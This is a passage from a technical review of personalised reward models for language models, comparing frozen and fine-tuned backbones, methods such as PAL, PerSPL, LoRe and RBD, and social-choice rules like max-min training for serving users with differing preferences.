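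A word count would correctly decide nearly every one of these comparisons, so the frozen features must either lack length or represent it in a form that the head couldn't learn to use. The second could happen if length has only a small effect on the features. Suppose one entry of the vector differs by only 0.01 between a short summary and a long one. Starting from a probability of 0.5, a gradient step of size 1 raises that entry's weight by 0.005 and the score gap by 0.00005. If the entry differed by 1, the same step would raise the gap by 0.5, or 10,000 times as much. PAL passed through the training data only once, which leaves little time to learn a large enough weight for such a small difference.

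The backbone processes the Reddit post and the summary together in PAL-A but separately in PAL-B. Processing them together could make the summary's length harder to recover from the combined vector. This may explain some of the 27-point gap between the two frozen versions, but Chen and colleagues didn't test it.

### The claim about frozen DistilBERT

Chen and colleagues also state that PAL-B on a frozen DistilBERT is on par with the best earlier method, P-DPO, with 1,000 times fewer parameters. The 79.5% in the table, which seems to contradict this, came from a different model, OPT-350M. DistilBERT is an encoder, a model built to represent text rather than write it. Both results could be true if length is easier to extract from DistilBERT's features than from OPT-350M's.

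The paper's tables support that explanation only for PAL-A:

| PAL-A backbone | Frozen, % | Trained, % |
|---|---|---|
| OPT-350M | 52.9 | 90.0 |
| DistilBERT | 73.0 | 91.8 |

Switching from one frozen backbone to another gained 20 points, but the two backbones were less than two points apart after training. Training lets a poorly suited backbone catch up by changing its features, which stay fixed when it is frozen.

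But even frozen DistilBERT with PAL-A was 18 points behind P-DPO. The claim that it is on par rests on PAL-B results that appear in a plot without an exact figure, so I would treat those results as weaker evidence than the numbers in the tables. The factor of 1,000 also counts only trained parameters. The model uses all of DistilBERT's parameters, about 66 million, for each new summary, and when they are included it is about 100 times smaller than P-DPO.

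### Features that have already learned preferences

Several small heads in earlier sections used features from a trained reward model. When MiCRo's heads on a three-billion-parameter backbone compete with ArmoRM, an eight-billion-parameter reward model, or when Xu and colleagues compare methods on cached features, the backbone has already been trained on a large preference dataset. If the original model's head was linear, a new linear head could reproduce all its scores without any new comparisons. Such results show that a trained reward model can be adapted with little further training, but not that a small head on general text features can replace one.

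A fair test would compare the same backbone before and after preference training, with the same kind of head and the same new comparisons. PAL's Pick-a-Pic experiment comes close, because PickScore is CLIP-H after fine-tuning on version 1. PAL-B trained on version 2 gave these accuracies:

| Frozen features | Clean pairs, % | Overlapping pairs, % |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP-H | 70.5 | 68.7 |
| PickScore | 70.2 | 74.8 |

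On clean pairs, PickScore's earlier preference training added nothing. The head had enough comparisons to learn, from general features, what PickScore's backbone had learned by fine-tuning. PickScore's features might have done better with only a few hundred comparisons, but the experiment did not test that.

PickScore's features raised accuracy on the overlapping pairs by six points because the backbone had already trained on those pairs. Leakage can therefore reach a new head through frozen features, even if the head's own training data are clean. Testing a personalised head on a public reward model requires checking the backbone's training data as well.

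Huo, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran the nearest thing to such a test for text in *Probing Preference Representations*. They froze reward models and general chat models and trained a linear classifier, called a probe, on each model's vectors. The probes predicted labels for six attributes of an answer, such as harmlessness, correctness and verbosity. On average, the best reward model built on Llama 3.1 8B scored 79.6%, compared with 75.2% for the chat model.

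These averages are hard to trust because two unrelated reward models, UltraRM-13B and RM-Gemma-2B, have the same six accuracies to within 0.1 points, but in a different order. Both probes probably gave every answer the most common label, and one row of the table has its columns in the wrong order. If so, always guessing the most common label would average 74.4%, and most of the general models scored lower.

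Harmlessness is more informative because the commonest label seems to cover only about 54.5% of the answers.

| General model | Accuracy, % | Reward model from the same family | Accuracy, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 80.4 | GPM-LLaMA-3.1-8B | 90.9 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 77.1 | FsfairX-LLaMA-3-RM | 83.2 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 68.6 | RM-Mistral-7B | 67.3 |
| Llama 2 13B Chat | 78.1 | UltraRM-13B | 54.5 |

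Preference training made harmlessness easier to detect with a probe in the two Llama 3 pairs, but a probe on UltraRM could not usefully detect it. On a harder version with three labels, UltraRM scored 48.0%, compared with 73.1% for Llama 2. Barreto and colleagues concluded that features learned from pooled preferences don't capture what users disagree about, and this kind of loss may be one reason.

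The pairs aren't perfectly matched, however. Some of the reward models weren't trained from the exact chat model they are compared with, and Meta had already tuned its chat models on human preferences. Huo and colleagues describe their baselines as trained reward models in one place but treat them as the untrained comparison elsewhere. The labels are also ratings of attributes rather than individual users' choices. So there is still no clean test of how preference training affects a backbone's usefulness for personalisation.

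### More labels favour a trained backbone

Sun and colleagues compared heads of about 0.6 million parameters on frozen Gemma 2B features with fine-tuned language models. They used prompts from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, but took the preferences from an existing reward model rather than from people. They varied the number of comparisons from 500 to 10,000 and added errors to about 5% to 45% of the labels.

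The small heads on frozen features beat a fine-tuned GPT-2 in every setting. They also matched or beat the fine-tuned Gemma 2B when labels were few or unreliable. On harmlessness they matched Gemma in every setting, but on helpfulness they fell behind as labels became more plentiful and accurate, because Gemma improved more with better data.

It makes sense that noisy labels favour the smaller model. In information-theoretic terms, a label with a 45% chance of error carries about a hundredth as much information as one with a 5% chance. Ten thousand of the noisier labels therefore carry about as much information as a hundred of the cleaner ones, which is very little for adjusting a whole backbone.

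An earlier study found the same pattern on a larger scale. In *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024) introduced GRM, the method behind MiCRo's backbone. They trained three kinds of reward model from Gemma 2B. For the first, they froze the backbone and trained a nonlinear head; for the second, they fine-tuned the whole model in the usual way; and for the third, GRM, they fine-tuned the backbone while preserving its ability to write text.

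| Training | Unified-Feedback, 40,000 pairs | Unified-Feedback, 400,000 pairs | HHH-Alignment, 40,000 pairs | HHH-Alignment, 400,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen backbone | 63.9 | 63.8 | 68.6 | 66.4 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 68.8 | 72.1 | 70.3 | 73.4 |
| GRM | 71.5 | 73.2 | 78.7 | 79.8 |

All the models were trained on Unified-Feedback, a large collection of preference data, so the first two columns test them on kinds of comparison similar to those in their training data. HHH-Alignment, which tests helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, differs from that data.

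Ten times as much data did not improve the frozen model on Unified-Feedback, while ordinary fine-tuning gained 3.3 points. The frozen model had apparently learned everything its head could extract from those features. On HHH-Alignment with 40,000 pairs, the frozen model scored only 1.7 points below ordinary fine-tuning. Much of what fine-tuning gained at that size therefore did not carry over to different data.

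GRM tries to prevent fine-tuning from damaging the backbone. A new reward head starts with random weights, and early training can distort useful features to suit it. GRM therefore keeps the original language-model head, which predicts text from the same vectors, and trains on

loss = (1 − α) · reward loss + α · text loss,

where α sets how strongly to protect the model's ability to write. In the version shown, the text loss encourages the model to keep assigning high probability to the chosen answers. With 40,000 pairs, GRM did better on HHH-Alignment than ordinary fine-tuning did with 400,000. Freezing protects the features too, but it also prevents them from improving.

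### The last layer may be the wrong one to read

A backbone computes a vector at every layer, and reward heads usually take the last one as input. In *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, Li, Fan and colleagues (October 2026) tested the other layers of Qwen3-VL, a family of models that process images and text. They froze each model and trained a single linear head, which has 2,048 parameters for the two-billion-parameter version.

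The training data needed no human preferences. An algorithm took captions from the web and changed a detail, such as "red fence" to "blue fence", and the head learned to score the original higher. This kept the length and style of the two captions nearly the same, so the head had to use the image.

An intermediate layer beat the last one by 5.8 points. The best layer was four below the top in the smallest model and twelve below in the two largest, plausibly because the final layers specialise in predicting the next token and discard some of the information needed to judge the whole answer. Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, found that preferred and rejected text answers become easier to tell apart in deeper layers. But they measured how similar the vectors were, not how accurately a head could rank the answers, so both findings can be true.

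With a 32-billion-parameter backbone, the linear head beat GPT-4o, a 2024 model, by 6.6 points on one benchmark of image-and-text judgments and roughly matched it on two others. But when Li and colleagues had the same backbone write out its judgments on one of those benchmarks, it scored 64.6%, while the head scored 59.9%. The backbone could therefore make distinctions that a linear head on one layer missed, although writing out a judgment takes much more computation.

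The head also learned less from ordinary preference data. With 15,000 pairs from RLAIF-V, a curated preference dataset, unfreezing the two-billion-parameter backbone raised accuracy by 11 points to 61.3%. On the altered captions, a head on the frozen backbone matched full fine-tuning. The backbone already represents whether an image contains a red fence, but the qualities that decide a typical preference are harder to extract from its vectors.

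Two heads with similar benchmark scores can also have learned different things. Li and colleagues split the altered captions according to whether CLIP could detect the change, then trained one head on each half. The two heads scored about the same on the benchmark, but differed by 6.4 points at detecting descriptions of things that weren't in the image.

### Small backbones and large reward models

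Another approach is to shrink the backbone itself. In *Tiny Reward Models*, Pan (2025) fine-tuned encoders with 150 million and 400 million parameters, keeping the lower layers frozen in some runs. Unlike adding a small head to a large backbone, shrinking the backbone reduces the compute needed to score new answers.

On RewardBench, a widely used test of reward models, the 400-million-parameter models scored 86.4% overall, compared with 91.0% for a 70-billion-parameter reward model. They scored slightly higher on reasoning (91.2% against 90.6%) but 11 points lower on chat, where taste probably matters most.

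The comparison favors the small models in two ways. First, the 86.4% comes from three separate models, one each for chat, reasoning and safety. A single model trained on all three kinds of data scored 75.6%. Second, the small models take both answers together as input, whereas a normal reward model scores each answer alone. This makes the choice easier but produces no reusable score, so comparing every pair among sixteen answers takes 120 runs instead of the sixteen needed to score each answer once.

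RewardBench scores are also an uncertain guide to results after reinforcement learning. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among the top models, higher scores went with worse results.

Its successor, *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), is harder. Most prompts come with one good answer and three bad ones, so guessing scores 25% instead of 50%. A sixth of the overall score comes from questions with several correct answers, and a good model shouldn't strongly prefer one correct answer over another. The benchmark was still in use in June 2026, when *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) tested judges on it.

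| Model on RewardBench 2, 2025 | Parameters | Score, % |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1 | 8 billion | 84.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted as a judge | Not disclosed | 79.5 |
| Llama-3.1-Instruct-RM-RB2 | 70 billion | 76.1 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.2 | 3 billion | 74.7 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1, earlier version | 8 billion | 73.1 |

The best model had eight billion parameters and beat one with 70 billion by eight points. It also beat its predecessor, of the same size and model family, by 11 points. So preference training can matter more than size, and a small head may gain more from a well-trained backbone than from a bigger one.

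None of the heads on frozen features in this section has a RewardBench 2 score, so we can't compare them directly with the best reward models. The benchmark also wouldn't measure how well they represent different tastes. Malik and colleagues chose to test accuracy because human preferences are subjective, and nearly all their examples have answers that are right or wrong for everyone.

### When freezing is enough

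Freezing the backbone during training lowers accuracy much more than freezing it only while adapting to a new person. When PAL-B's backbone was trained on the Reddit data and then frozen for unseen users, accuracy was 91.6%, about one point below the score for seen users. When the backbone stayed frozen throughout, accuracy for unseen users was 74.7%. Ten comparisons are enough to set a few weights but not to retrain a backbone, so freezing it for each new person is sensible, but deciding whether to train it on the population first is harder.

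Frozen features are enough when they already separate outputs along the qualities that people judge. CLIP's features seem to do this for how well an image fits its prompt, and many chat models' features seem to do it for harmlessness. Frozen features are also a good choice when labels are scarce or unreliable, because a fine-tuned backbone has little to learn from. A backbone already trained as a reward model can help further if its original data covered similar judgments.

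Features are more likely to be inadequate when a frozen head stops improving as the data grow but a fine-tuned model keeps improving, as happened with Gemma 2B. An intermediate layer, a nonlinear head and longer training are worth trying before unfreezing the backbone, in case the features encode the information only weakly. If none of these helps, adding the missing quality as a feature may take less compute than training the backbone. For the Reddit users, adding the word count would be enough.

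If the backbone does need training, training it with user identifiers, as PAL-Large and reward features do, helps preserve the distinctions that users disagree about. But training cannot recover hidden context, such as the picture a Pick-a-Pic user had in mind, so the user has to provide it.

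## Do the learned differences between users predict what real people prefer?

The evidence conflicts. In several tests on real people, personalised reward models beat a single shared head, usually by a few points. But when researchers separated what a model had learned about everyone from what it had learned about each person, the personal part did not measurably improve predictions.

### PerSPL: learning from answers nobody has judged

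A language model can write answers much faster than a person can compare them. Xu and colleagues propose PerSPL (personalised semi-supervised preference learning), which supplements each user's comparisons with unjudged answers. It keeps LoRe's design, but also predicts which unjudged answers each user would like and trains on those predictions.

To make such guesses, PerSPL needs scores that are comparable across prompts, and ordinary training doesn't provide them. Suppose a model scores two answers to one prompt 101 and 100, and two answers to another prompt 1 and 0. Both rankings may be right, but any threshold between 1 and 100 would count both answers to the first prompt as good and both answers to the second as bad. PerSPL therefore adds a small penalty to the loss,

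0.01 · ((r(chosen) + r(rejected)) / 2)²,

averaged over comparisons. This pulls the midpoint of each pair towards zero. With perfect centring, both pairs in the example would become 0.5 and −0.5.

PerSPL next fits a curve for each user that gives the probability that the user would choose an answer with a given score. The curve never falls as the score rises. Suppose a user has made three comparisons, and the model gives the chosen answers scores of 0.8, 0.6 and −0.2 and the rejected ones −0.9, −0.4 and 0.1. The best such curve is 0 up to −0.4, 0.5 from −0.2 to 0.1, and 1 from 0.6 upwards. With a confidence threshold of 0.8, PerSPL marks an unjudged answer that scores 0.7 as liked and one that scores −0.6 as disliked, and it ignores one that scores 0.

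PerSPL then resets the model to random values, trains it on the real comparisons and the guesses together, makes new guesses, and repeats the process. The guesses come from the model's own scores, so they contain no new judgments by the user. The pool can still help because it covers a wider range of answers than the user has compared.

### Results on TL;DR and Chatbot Arena

The table gives pairwise accuracy for seen users, in percent, with the standard deviation over five runs. Each TL;DR worker supplied 100 training comparisons, and each Chatbot Arena visitor supplied 25. Group preference optimisation (GPO) feeds a person's earlier comparisons to a small transformer, which predicts the next choice.

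| Method | TL;DR, real workers | Chatbot Arena, real visitors |
|---|---|---|
| Features' original reward model | 64.5 ± 0.8 | 80.3 ± 1.4 |
| Single head | 63.2 ± 4.8 | 80.3 ± 2.0 |
| GPO | 63.8 ± 2.5 | 79.4 ± 1.7 |
| LoRe | 65.3 ± 1.5 | 81.3 ± 2.1 |
| MRM | 70.0 ± 1.0 | 80.7 ± 1.4 |
| PerSPL | 70.7 ± 1.2 | 83.0 ± 3.0 |
| PAL, smaller backbone | 56.9 ± 1.6 | 58.4 ± 3.0 |
| VPL, smaller backbone | 57.0 ± 0.8 | 64.9 ± 3.1 |

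PerSPL also scored highest for unseen users, with 70.1% on TL;DR and 81.0% on Chatbot Arena. PAL and VPL still used their much smaller backbones in these tests, so their low scores are weak evidence about either method.

Xu and colleagues also compared PerSPL with the best baseline run by run. On TL;DR, it beat MRM by 0.8 points for seen users, with a 95% interval of 0.3 to 1.4. On Chatbot Arena, it beat LoRe by 2.2 points over all users, with an interval of 0.8 to 3.2. These intervals cover only the variation between five runs. The Chatbot Arena runs all used the same 38 people and the same 571 test comparisons; they differed only in which people counted as seen. A lead of 2.2 points is about 13 of those comparisons, and it might not hold for a different 38 people.

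Most of PerSPL's lead over LoRe on TL;DR comes from how Xu and colleagues trained the head, and little of it comes from the unlabelled answers. Both methods use the same kind of basis and weights, but PerSPL scored 69.5% for seen workers without the unlabelled answers or the centring penalty, 4.2 points above LoRe. Adding both raised the score to 70.7%. Adding only the unlabelled answers lowered it from 69.5% to 63.7%, probably because the model was then training on bad guesses.

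A better training procedure might have raised the single head's score too, because its 4,096 weights were learned from only 2,000 comparisons on TL;DR. PerSPL used a two-column basis on that dataset. Xu and colleagues don't report a one-column run, which would have given every user the same reward function and shown how much of the 69.5% depends on personalisation.

### Separating the shared part from the personal part

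Reward basis decomposition (RBD), the method of Eldagla and colleagues, makes this kind of check possible within a single fitted model. It writes each user's weights as the sum of a population average w̄ and a personal deviation δ_u:

r_u = e · V · (w̄ + δ_u).

The product V · w̄ is the shared direction, which scores outputs for all users. Setting every δ_u to zero reduces the model to a single linear head, and the drop in accuracy measures the personal terms' contribution.

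In the earlier LoRe example, the two basis functions have score gaps of 1.15 and −1.05 between outputs A and B. If w̄ is (0.5, 0.1), the shared gap is 0.47, so the model predicts A without a user deviation. A user with a deviation of (−0.6, 0.2) has a personal gap of −0.90, which brings the total to −0.43 and changes the prediction to B. A deviation too small to reverse any shared gap could still improve the predicted probabilities, but it would not change pairwise accuracy.

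On Community Alignment, the original reward head scored 64.0% on held-out comparisons. RBD scored 3.0 points higher, and LoRe, fitted to the same data, scored 3.2 points lower. LoRe had memorised its training comparisons, scoring 99.5% on them but 61% on held-out ones. RBD, which penalises large weights, scored 72.5% on training comparisons and 67% on held-out ones.

Removing RBD's personal terms changed its accuracy by −0.0007 ± 0.0019, which is about six of the 9,010 held-out comparisons. All of the three-point gain came from the shared direction. Eldagla and colleagues checked two obvious objections:

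- The penalty on personal terms might have been suppressing them. Nine different strengths, including no penalty at all, gave the same result.
- Most users might have supplied too little data. The personal terms added nothing even for the 141 users with at least 200 comparisons, or for the 37 with at least 250.

They also fitted deviations for 60 unseen users, keeping the basis and the average weights fixed. The original head scored 63.8% for these users.

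| Comparisons from each new user | Shared direction only, % | With personal terms, % | Difference, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 66.6 | 65.4 | −1.2 ± 1.3 |
| 10 | 66.6 | 65.5 | −1.1 ± 1.0 |
| 25 | 66.6 | 66.3 | −0.3 ± 0.4 |
| 50 | 66.6 | 66.1 | −0.5 ± 0.3 |

The drop after adapting to new users with five comparisons is within its spread across three runs, so it does not prove that adapting does harm. But adapting produced no gain with any number of comparisons tested, whereas the shared direction gained almost three points on people who were not in its training data.

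PRISM gave a similar result. On one split, the shared direction scored 63.3% and the original head 59.0%, while a user's own direction did no better than another user's.

The shared direction seems to capture something most contributors to a dataset have in common. Eldagla and colleagues split 941 Community Alignment users into two halves and fitted each half separately. The first half's direction predicted the second half's choices with 67.0% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for the second half's own direction. But a direction learned on PRISM scored only 59.8% on Community Alignment, below the original head. The shared direction may therefore reflect a dataset's prompts, candidate answers and instructions as much as general human taste.

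### Could this test have found a personal taste?

A null result could mean that the method can't detect differences between users, so Eldagla and colleagues ran two controls with planted preferences. On their 60 simulated users, a user's own direction scored an average of 40 points higher than another user's.

The second control used PRISM's real answers and its small amount of data per user. The researchers picked a direction in feature space, removed any preference the data already showed along it, and added an artificial one, so that half the users liked that direction and half disliked it. With about 15 comparisons per user, the artificial preference raised accuracy from 54% to 83%. Users' own directions scored 88%, and one direction for everyone scored 57%. This suggests that about 15 comparisons can be enough to learn a user's personal taste.

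The planted taste was very strong, though, at half the median length of the difference between two answers' feature vectors. If those differences were spread evenly over all 4,096 dimensions, the typical difference along any one direction would be 1/64 of that length, and the planted signal would be 32 times as large. Real features are not spread so evenly, but a taste that shows up only slightly in each choice would be much harder to recover.

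Both controls also computed users' choices from the feature vectors, so the features necessarily contained the planted taste. Real people may care about something the backbone doesn't represent, and neither control tests for that.

Eldagla and colleagues say that their result concerns what RBD can recover from these features and data, and that weaker or differently encoded preferences may exist. They tested one backbone and two datasets. PRISM has a median of 15 held-out comparisons per user, so any one person's accuracy is uncertain by about 12 points. Averaging over 1,029 users removes most of this noise, so the test can detect a general benefit. But it could miss a few people who benefit a lot, especially if personal terms make predictions slightly worse for everyone else. Even with simulated users, RBD matched only about half to the direction planted for them.

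### The correction to LoRe's accuracies

Eldagla and colleagues could not reproduce LoRe's original results, which had looked like strong evidence for personalisation on real people. When they corrected the formatting error described earlier, held-out accuracy fell from about 98% to 59%, level with the original reward head.

Besides affecting the headline accuracy, the formatting error made every column of the basis converge on the same direction, which detected the extra brackets and quotation marks, so the columns no longer described different tastes. In 151 of 12,999 conversation turns, there was no rejected reply, and the code used an empty pair of brackets instead.

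Eldagla and colleagues report a second error in the same code. LoRe can keep its basis from drifting too far by pulling it towards the weights of the original reward head. The code loaded the backbone without that head and used a column from an internal layer instead. The same column served as the baseline reward model, so LoRe was compared with a direction that had never been trained to score answers.

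Eldagla and colleagues write that Bose and colleagues, in private correspondence, attributed the inflated accuracies to the preprocessing, but cite no published correction. The code is public, so other researchers can check both errors.

A low-rank basis could still be useful despite the correction, because LoRe scored well above a single head for unseen TL;DR workers in Xu and colleagues' tests. Those tests cannot have had the same formatting error, because accuracy would then have been close to 100%.

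### Written personas and a strong shared baseline

A personalised model can also describe its user in words. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues, 2025) asks a language model to guess which of two answers a user preferred and explain why. The method discards the explanations that led to wrong guesses and has the model write a persona from the rest, such as someone who values structure and precision. The persona and a few of the user's past choices then go into the prompt of a language model that judges new pairs.

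PersonalRewardBench tests this with data from 131 Chatbot Arena users and 723 PRISM participants. It includes only users with at least five comparisons, prompts that GPT-4o-mini rated as leaving room for personal taste, and pairs on which five language-model judges disagreed. This selection favours personalisation because it removes many of the pairs on which everyone would agree. The table gives accuracy in percent for methods built on Llama 3.1 8B.

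| Method | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted judge, no information about the user | 53.7 | 52.8 |
| Prompted judge with persona and examples | 61.6 | 55.2 |
| GPO | 56.7 | 56.5 |
| VPL | 54.9 | 58.2 |
| PAL | 56.7 | 54.2 |
| Single fine-tuned reward model | 68.3 | 64.3 |
| Single fine-tuned reward model, with personas | 67.3 | 63.1 |
| Single fine-tuned reward model, with personas and examples | 69.7 | 62.7 |

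The persona and examples helped the prompted judge, especially on Chatbot Arena. But a fine-tuned reward model given no information about individual users beat GPO, VPL and PAL by at least six points on PRISM and more than 11 on Chatbot Arena. This model had an advantage because it trained on the unfiltered datasets, which contain far more comparisons than the personalised methods received. Adding personas to it changed its accuracy by less than the margin of error, which was about 5.5 points on Chatbot Arena and 1.7 on PRISM.

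Ryan and colleagues also found that the judge's accuracy on Chatbot Arena rose by about 0.8 points for each additional comparison from a user, up to 15. This is consistent with the judge learning about each user, but there are other possible explanations. Only active users can supply 15 comparisons, so the results at higher counts come from a different group of people than the results at lower counts. The added examples may also teach the judge what visitors to the site generally like.

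Their best evidence for real individual differences comes from participants' stated preferences rather than from accuracy. PRISM participants had written a sentence or two about what they wanted from a language model. GPT-4o-mini compared these statements with personas that Llama 3.3 70B had written from the participants' choices. It rated the match as strong for 56% of participants when the persona was their own, and for about 46% when it was a random participant's. So people's choices reveal only a little about their stated preferences.

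### How much disagreement was there to learn?

*When Personalization Meets Reality* compared eight methods on the same three datasets and found that their accuracy differed by up to 36% when users strongly disagreed. The only real people in the comparison were the five most active TL;DR workers, who disagreed much less. Each sided with the majority on 81% to 87% of pairs.

A perfect model of the majority's taste would therefore have scored 81% to 87% for these workers. Personal tastes and careless answers make up the remaining 13 to 19 points. The majority vote probably includes the worker's own vote, in which case the true agreement is somewhat lower.

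Single reward models in the other TL;DR tests scored only 59% to 65%. Those tests used more workers, so the figures aren't exactly comparable, but the gap between 65% and 81% suggests that these models are still far from fully learning shared preferences. A method that learns shared preferences better can gain many points on TL;DR without learning anything about individuals.

### Explaining the conflict

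A better shared head has the most direct support as an explanation. It accounts for RBD's whole gain on Community Alignment, and it fits Ryan and colleagues' finding that one well-trained model beats three personalised ones. It may also explain why, in Xu and colleagues' tests, LoRe scored 65.3% for seen TL;DR workers, who had supplied 100 comparisons each, but 68.4% for unseen workers who had supplied 50. If the gain came from learning each person's preferences, LoRe should have scored at least as high for the seen workers.

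Too few comparisons cannot be the whole explanation, since RBD's personal terms failed even for people with 250. But a weak taste could still go undetected. Fitting K free weights to n comparisons raises the expected loss on new comparisons by about K/(2n), because of estimation error. If the personal part of the score gap has a standard deviation of s, knowing it exactly would lower the loss by about s²/8. Fitting it without a penalty therefore pays only when

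s² > 4K/n.

With eight weights and 135 training comparisons, roughly the number the median Community Alignment user had, s must exceed about 0.5. If the shared gap has a standard deviation of 1, knowing a taste of that size perfectly would raise accuracy by about 1.5 points, from 67.5% to 69%. RBD could easily miss anything smaller, though good penalties would let it recover some of the benefit. Its result is therefore compatible with small personal differences, but not with the large ones that simulated users have.

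The features may also omit what people disagree about. Eldagla and colleagues used a backbone already trained as a reward model on pooled preferences, and Barreto and colleagues' simulations suggest that such features can miss individual tastes. Lee and colleagues' method trains the backbone, so it offers a partial check. On PRISM it beat a single model with the same backbone by 1.7 points over all users, so training the features didn't show large differences there either. Its lead over PAL was widest, at 1.9 points, when each new user had given only one comparison. One choice tells us very little about a person, so some of that lead probably comes from better shared functions or from PAL fitting its weights badly.

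Finally, people may have few stable tastes that affect these choices. The three-day retest suggests that people often contradict themselves, but none of the accuracy tests above measured how often its own users did. *When Personalization Meets Reality* could not report how consistently TL;DR workers answer.

### A comparison that would separate the explanations

The most useful experiment would compare each user's own weights with a well-trained shared head and with another user's weights. It would vary the number of comparisons per user and whether the backbone is trained, and it would have users judge some pairs twice. Each explanation predicts a different result for this experiment.

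| Explanation | Frozen features, few comparisons | Frozen features, many comparisons | Backbone trained with user identifiers | Repeated judgments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little stable disagreement | No gain over the shared head | No gain | No gain | People agree with themselves barely more than with others |
| Too few comparisons | No gain | Own weights win | Own weights win if data are plentiful | People agree with themselves more than with others |
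| Features omit the differences | No gain | No gain | Own weights win | People agree with themselves more than with others |

The better shared head has no row of its own because it can occur alongside any of these. If it explains some or all of a personalised method's published gain, the shared head should beat the original reward model, and the gain should shrink or vanish when the shared head is the baseline.

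TL;DR has enough data to vary the number of comparisons per worker. *One Adapts to Any* reports 40 workers with about 3,750 labelled pairs each, and Xu and colleagues gave their models 100 or 150 of these pairs per seen worker. PRISM could not support the same test because its participants averaged about six conversations. But TL;DR workers all did the same summarising task under instructions, so a null result there would not rule out differences in everyday use. The 941 Community Alignment users with at least 100 comparisons would make a better second population.

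The tests on frozen features would need little compute, since each of Eldagla and colleagues' fits took about three minutes on an ordinary processor once the features were stored. Training the backbone would need more, and collecting the repeated judgments would require going back to the annotators or recruiting new ones.

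## What happens when such rewards are used to choose or train outputs?

Even if rewards predicted everyone's choices perfectly, they would not determine what a system should produce, because a default answer, a public notice or a single trained model has to serve everyone.

### Four rules and three outputs

Suppose type 1 makes up 70% of users and type 2 makes up 30%, and both types' scores are on a common scale.

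| Output | Type 1 (70%) | Type 2 (30%) | Average over users | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 1 | 3.1 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 2.3 | 2 |
| C | 0 | 4 | 1.2 | 0 |

Four rules give four different results:

- One output per user gives A to type 1 and C to type 2, so everyone gets 4.
- The best average is A.
- The best result for the worst-off type (max-min) is B, which neither type scores below 2.
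- Reproducing the division of opinion means returning A for 70% of requests and C for 30%, whoever is asking. Type 1 then gets 2.8 on average and type 2 gets 1.9.

An ordinary pooled reward model would also choose A, which wins 65% of comparisons with B and 70% with C.

A system that can vary its output can improve on B under the max-min rule. Returning A a quarter of the time and B otherwise gives both types an average of 2.5, and no other mix gives the worse-off type a higher average. This mix also maximises the average score when the two types are weighted equally. Max-min has in effect replaced the weights of 70% and 30% with 50% and 50%, which depend only on the scores.

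The max-min choice depends on each type's zero point, which comparisons do not determine, as the first section's example showed. Changing the zero points does not affect which output has the best average, but that choice depends on whether a unit of score means the same for both types. Tripling type 2's scores, for example, would give B the best average.

Comparisons alone can therefore lead to a poor average reward. The social-choice survey by Halpern and colleagues gives bounds on the loss, assuming that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that people choose with probability σ(λ · gap), where a larger λ means more consistent choices. In the worst case, when λ is large, the best possible average reward is at least about λ times what a system gets by maximising a pooled Bradley–Terry reward. With one comparison per person, no rule can guarantee a factor below about λ/2. The problem is harder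 when people choose consistently, because if someone always picks the better output, their choices don't show how much better it is.

Maximal lotteries achieve that best guarantee without using scores. A maximal lottery is a mix of outputs that wins at least half its comparisons, on average, against any other mix. In the example, it always returns A, because A beats both alternatives. Suppose instead that three equal groups rank the outputs A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Each output then loses to another by two to one, and the maximal lottery returns each a third of the time. Nash learning from human feedback trains a language model towards such a mix.

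### Max-min training and the smallest type

After clustering users into types, Chakraborty and colleagues train one language model for all of them on the max-min objective:

maximise over π: min_k { E[r_k(x, y)] − (1/β) · KL(π ‖ π₀) }.

Here π is the model in training, π₀ is the model it started from, and the expectation is over prompts x and the answers y that π generates. The KL term is the usual penalty for drifting from π₀. *MPO* (2025) explains that the resulting model prioritizes whichever reward is doing worst. Training can alternate between finding the type with the lowest value and taking a reinforcement-learning step to increase that type's reward.

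Chakraborty and colleagues motivate the max-min objective with a theorem about how much a group loses when a model trains on the pooled reward instead of the group's own. The loss has a lower bound proportional to ε(1 − s), where s is the group's share of the feedback and ε measures how distinctive its preferences are, so the guaranteed loss is largest for small, distinctive groups. The paper calls this an impossibility result for single rewards, but a max-min model also gives some group less than its own best model would, because no single model can be best for two groups that want different things.

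Their demonstration uses film reviews from IMDB. The majority cares almost only about positive sentiment, and the minority almost only about brevity. A language model trained on one pooled reward wrote very positive text but did not keep it short. They report that max-min training outperformed existing methods with both GPT-2 and the larger Tulu2-7B. The IMDB groups are a favourable case, however, because a review can be both short and positive, whereas no single output is the favourite of both Types 1 and 2 in the table.

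The main objection to the max-min objective is that it ignores how many people belong to each type. Adding a third type with 1% of users, whose reward head scores A at 2, B at 0.5 and C at 3, would make the lowest scores 1 for A, 0.5 for B and 0 for C. The max-min choice would then move from B to A, although the averages would barely change. If the 0.5 is an estimation error and the true score is 2, one badly fitted head would have changed the output for everyone.

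Such errors are likely to matter because taking the minimum favors estimates that are too low. If ten types all truly value an output at 2, and each estimate has an independent error with a standard deviation of 1, the lowest estimate will be about 0.5 on average. Types with few people usually have the least data, so their errors tend to be the largest.

Estimating a small group's reward remains a problem for max-min, even if its defenders can argue that an egalitarian rule is meant to ignore group size. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, find that MaxMin-RLHF performs poorly when the worst-off group is a minority. Instead of fitting a separate reward model to each group, they learn traits that the groups share, which lets a small group benefit from other people's comparisons. They report a win rate up to 20% better than with MaxMin-RLHF.

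Another possible repair is to limit each type's influence. Max-min is equivalent to giving the types the weights least favourable to each mix, then choosing the mix with the best average. A developer could cap each type's weight at three times its population share, so that the 1% type never counts for more than 3%. If only one output is chosen in the example, B then wins with or without the third type. Choosing the cap requires a judgment about fairness, and with a cap of twice the population share, A would win.

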